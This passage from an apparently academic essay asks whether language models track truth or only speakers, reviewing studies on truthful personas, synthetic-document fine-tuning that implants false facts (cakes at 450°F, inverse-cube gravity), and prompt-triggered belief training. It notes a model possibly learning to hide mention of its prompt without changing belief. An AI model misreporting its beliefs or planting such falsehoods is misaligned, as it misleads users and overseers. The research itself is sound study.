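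None of this shows that the model stops representing the facts when it plays a role. An actor can play a man who thinks he is a god without believing it himself, and if we could read the actor's brain, we might find both the character's opinions and his own. To show that a model also represents both, researchers would need to find a second signal that stays fixed even in roles they hadn't used to find it. They would also need to show that altering this signal changes the model's answers after the role-play ends. If they searched thoroughly and found only signals that change with the role, the speaker reading would be much more plausible.

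### Learning from truthful speakers

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose a way a model could learn to track speakers. Internet text comes from many sources, and those that are reliable on one subject tend to be reliable on others. Reliable sources also share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that groups them into a "truthful persona" can predict that a new source with these features will be right about subjects the model has never seen it discuss.

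Joshi and colleagues showed that a probe could predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully before it wrote any of the answer. The probe did better than guessing but was far from reliable. Its only input was the model's activations for the question, so it can't have been classifying the answer itself. It may have relied on how the question was phrased, for example whether the question assumed that a myth was true.

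They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others. The questions are unrelated, so learning that blood type has no effect on personality shouldn't help the model answer one about the climate. According to an automatic judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Training on *untruthful* answers lowered it to 10 per cent. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so the improvement wasn't just due to practice at answering questions.

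Alpaca must have learned something general, but it may apply only to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, human judges rated 54 per cent of Alpaca's answers truthful before training on truthful answers and 59 per cent afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on untruthful answers had a clear effect on these questions too, reducing the figure to 31 per cent.

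Joshi and colleagues studied the cause by training small models from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each symbol had two possible meanings, so combining 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). The researchers randomly picked one meaning of each symbol as the true one. Every training equation began with a speaker's name. Truthful speakers used the true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20 per cent.

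In the main test, the model saw speakers A, B and C use all four symbols, but saw D, E, F and G use only the first three. In one version, A and B were truthful about every symbol and C about none. The model predicted that G, who had been truthful about the first three symbols, would also be truthful about the fourth, and that D, who had been untruthful about the first three, would be untruthful about the fourth. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two symbols, with little overlap. There the model tended to predict that G would be untruthful about the fourth symbol, because the speaker most like G had been untruthful about it.

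The model also seemed to compute both answers before selecting one. Probes recovered the true answer to an equation at least 92 per cent of the time and the false one at least 79 per cent, whoever was speaking. They recovered the answer to an unrelated calculation less than half the time.

This design shows that a model can generalise from truthful speakers to new questions by tracking speakers. If the researchers had called the other meaning of every symbol true, the training data would have been exactly the same, but A and B would have been the liars. The model therefore couldn't have learned from the data which group was right. In a larger model, we might take the same generalisation as evidence of a grasp of truth.

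Real text is different, because the world partly determines what people write. Reliable sources agree with one another, and also with weather records, receipts and the results of experiments. To test whether a model uses this agreement, we could add such records to the invented data. Suppose A and B are right about every symbol but the fourth, and the data also include readings from a counting machine that nobody in the data comments on. If we ask what the fourth symbol really does, a model that follows reliable speakers should repeat A and B's mistake. A model that has learned something about truth should answer according to the machine's readings, while still predicting that A and B will get it wrong. This would test the Contrast platitude.

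### Implanting a false fact

Since 2025, several researchers have tried to make models believe particular falsehoods. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true, and the researchers train another model on them along with ordinary web text. The false claims included that cakes usually bake at 450°F (the normal temperature is 350°F) and that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it actually follows an inverse square law).

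Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 such claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested whether the model used each claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually did, except with the most absurd claims. Stating the claim persuasively in the prompt worked about as well on these tests, but a method that edits a model's parameters directly worked poorly.

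The prompted models mostly stopped asserting the claim when challenged, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept asserting it. In one test, the researchers told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it really believed. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Letting a fine-tuned model reason for longer made almost no difference. One such model wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F.

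Claims that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Sticking to a claim when challenged isn't always a sign of having the concept of truth. Someone who does so whatever anyone tells her follows the Norm of Belief poorly. However, the model had thousands of documents in favour of 450°F, and a person with that much apparent evidence might reasonably distrust a stranger who argued against it. A better test would compare bare insistence with good evidence, such as an oven log showing a series of burnt cakes. A model that aims at truth should change its answer only in response to the good evidence.

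Ordinary truth probes usually marked the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, but they did the same for the prompted models, which dropped the claim under pressure. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true claims and 20 false ones in a smaller model and looked for any direction that distinguished the false ones from true claims. They found one for most of the false claims, but not for the most plausible ones about recent events. They add that such a direction doesn't prove the model disbelieves the claim, since it may instead reflect an unusual style in the synthetic documents.

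Slocum and colleagues had to train a new model for each false claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained one model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They counted a response as showing belief only if it relied on the claim and didn't mention the markers or the prompt. On simple questions about claims it was not trained on, the model showed belief 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. As with the prompted models, these beliefs were weaker when a user pushed back.

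A further stage of training rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it also makes the measure harder to trust. The model may have learned to avoid mentioning the prompt without changing what it believes.

They therefore also looked inside the model, using a method that translates activations into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model produced many of these when it read a false claim between the markers, and the trained model produced few. The models they had fine-tuned on a single false claim are more informative, because they showed little sign of rejecting that claim but still reacted to *other* false claims as false. The training had changed the models' judgment of one claim without disabling whatever produces such judgments. A person who has the concept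 of truth would respond in roughly the same way after being misinformed about one subject. However, fine-tuning on a single claim also made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones.

### Belief or role-play

The speaker reading can explain all of these results if the models have learned to play someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can't assume a model believes a claim just because researchers trained it to. We have to check in the same ways as with any other model, and the same worries about role-play apply. When told to say what they really believed, the fine-tuned models mostly kept their claims. That instruction should have ended a superficial performance, but a model can also play a character who insists that he is sincere.

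Some informal evidence suggests that who is speaking affects what models come to accept more than the word "false" does. By the negation platitude, "The following is false: cakes bake at 450°F" amounts to "Cakes do not bake at 450°F". A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect* says that models learn very different things from training on these two forms. The commenter adds that people don't generally make this mistake, and that nobody who read the post came away thinking that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic medal. Another user, gabeorosan, followed up with some fine-tuning experiments. Labelling a document as false had little effect on whether the model came to accept its claims, but attributing it to a known fiction writer or having a credible expert deny it reduced acceptance significantly.

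People also trust experts more than novelists, so it is reasonable for the models to be sensitive to the source, but it is odd that they ignore the label. If larger and more careful studies confirm that they do, these models do not apply a basic principle about truth when they learn from text, even if they apply it correctly to a sentence in a prompt.

Implanting false facts through training documents could test whether a model distinguishes what is true from what people say, if the documents were written differently. In current documents, nearly every source agrees with the false claim, so a model could learn it as what people say, as what a certain kind of author says or as what is true. Researchers could instead write documents in which every baker and every cookbook gives 350°F, but cakes come out properly only at 450°F and nobody notices. A model that had learned only how such people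 talk would set a smart oven to 350°F. If a model set the oven to 450°F, predicted that the bakers would say 350°F and called them mistaken, it would be distinguishing what is true from what every speaker in its new training data believes.
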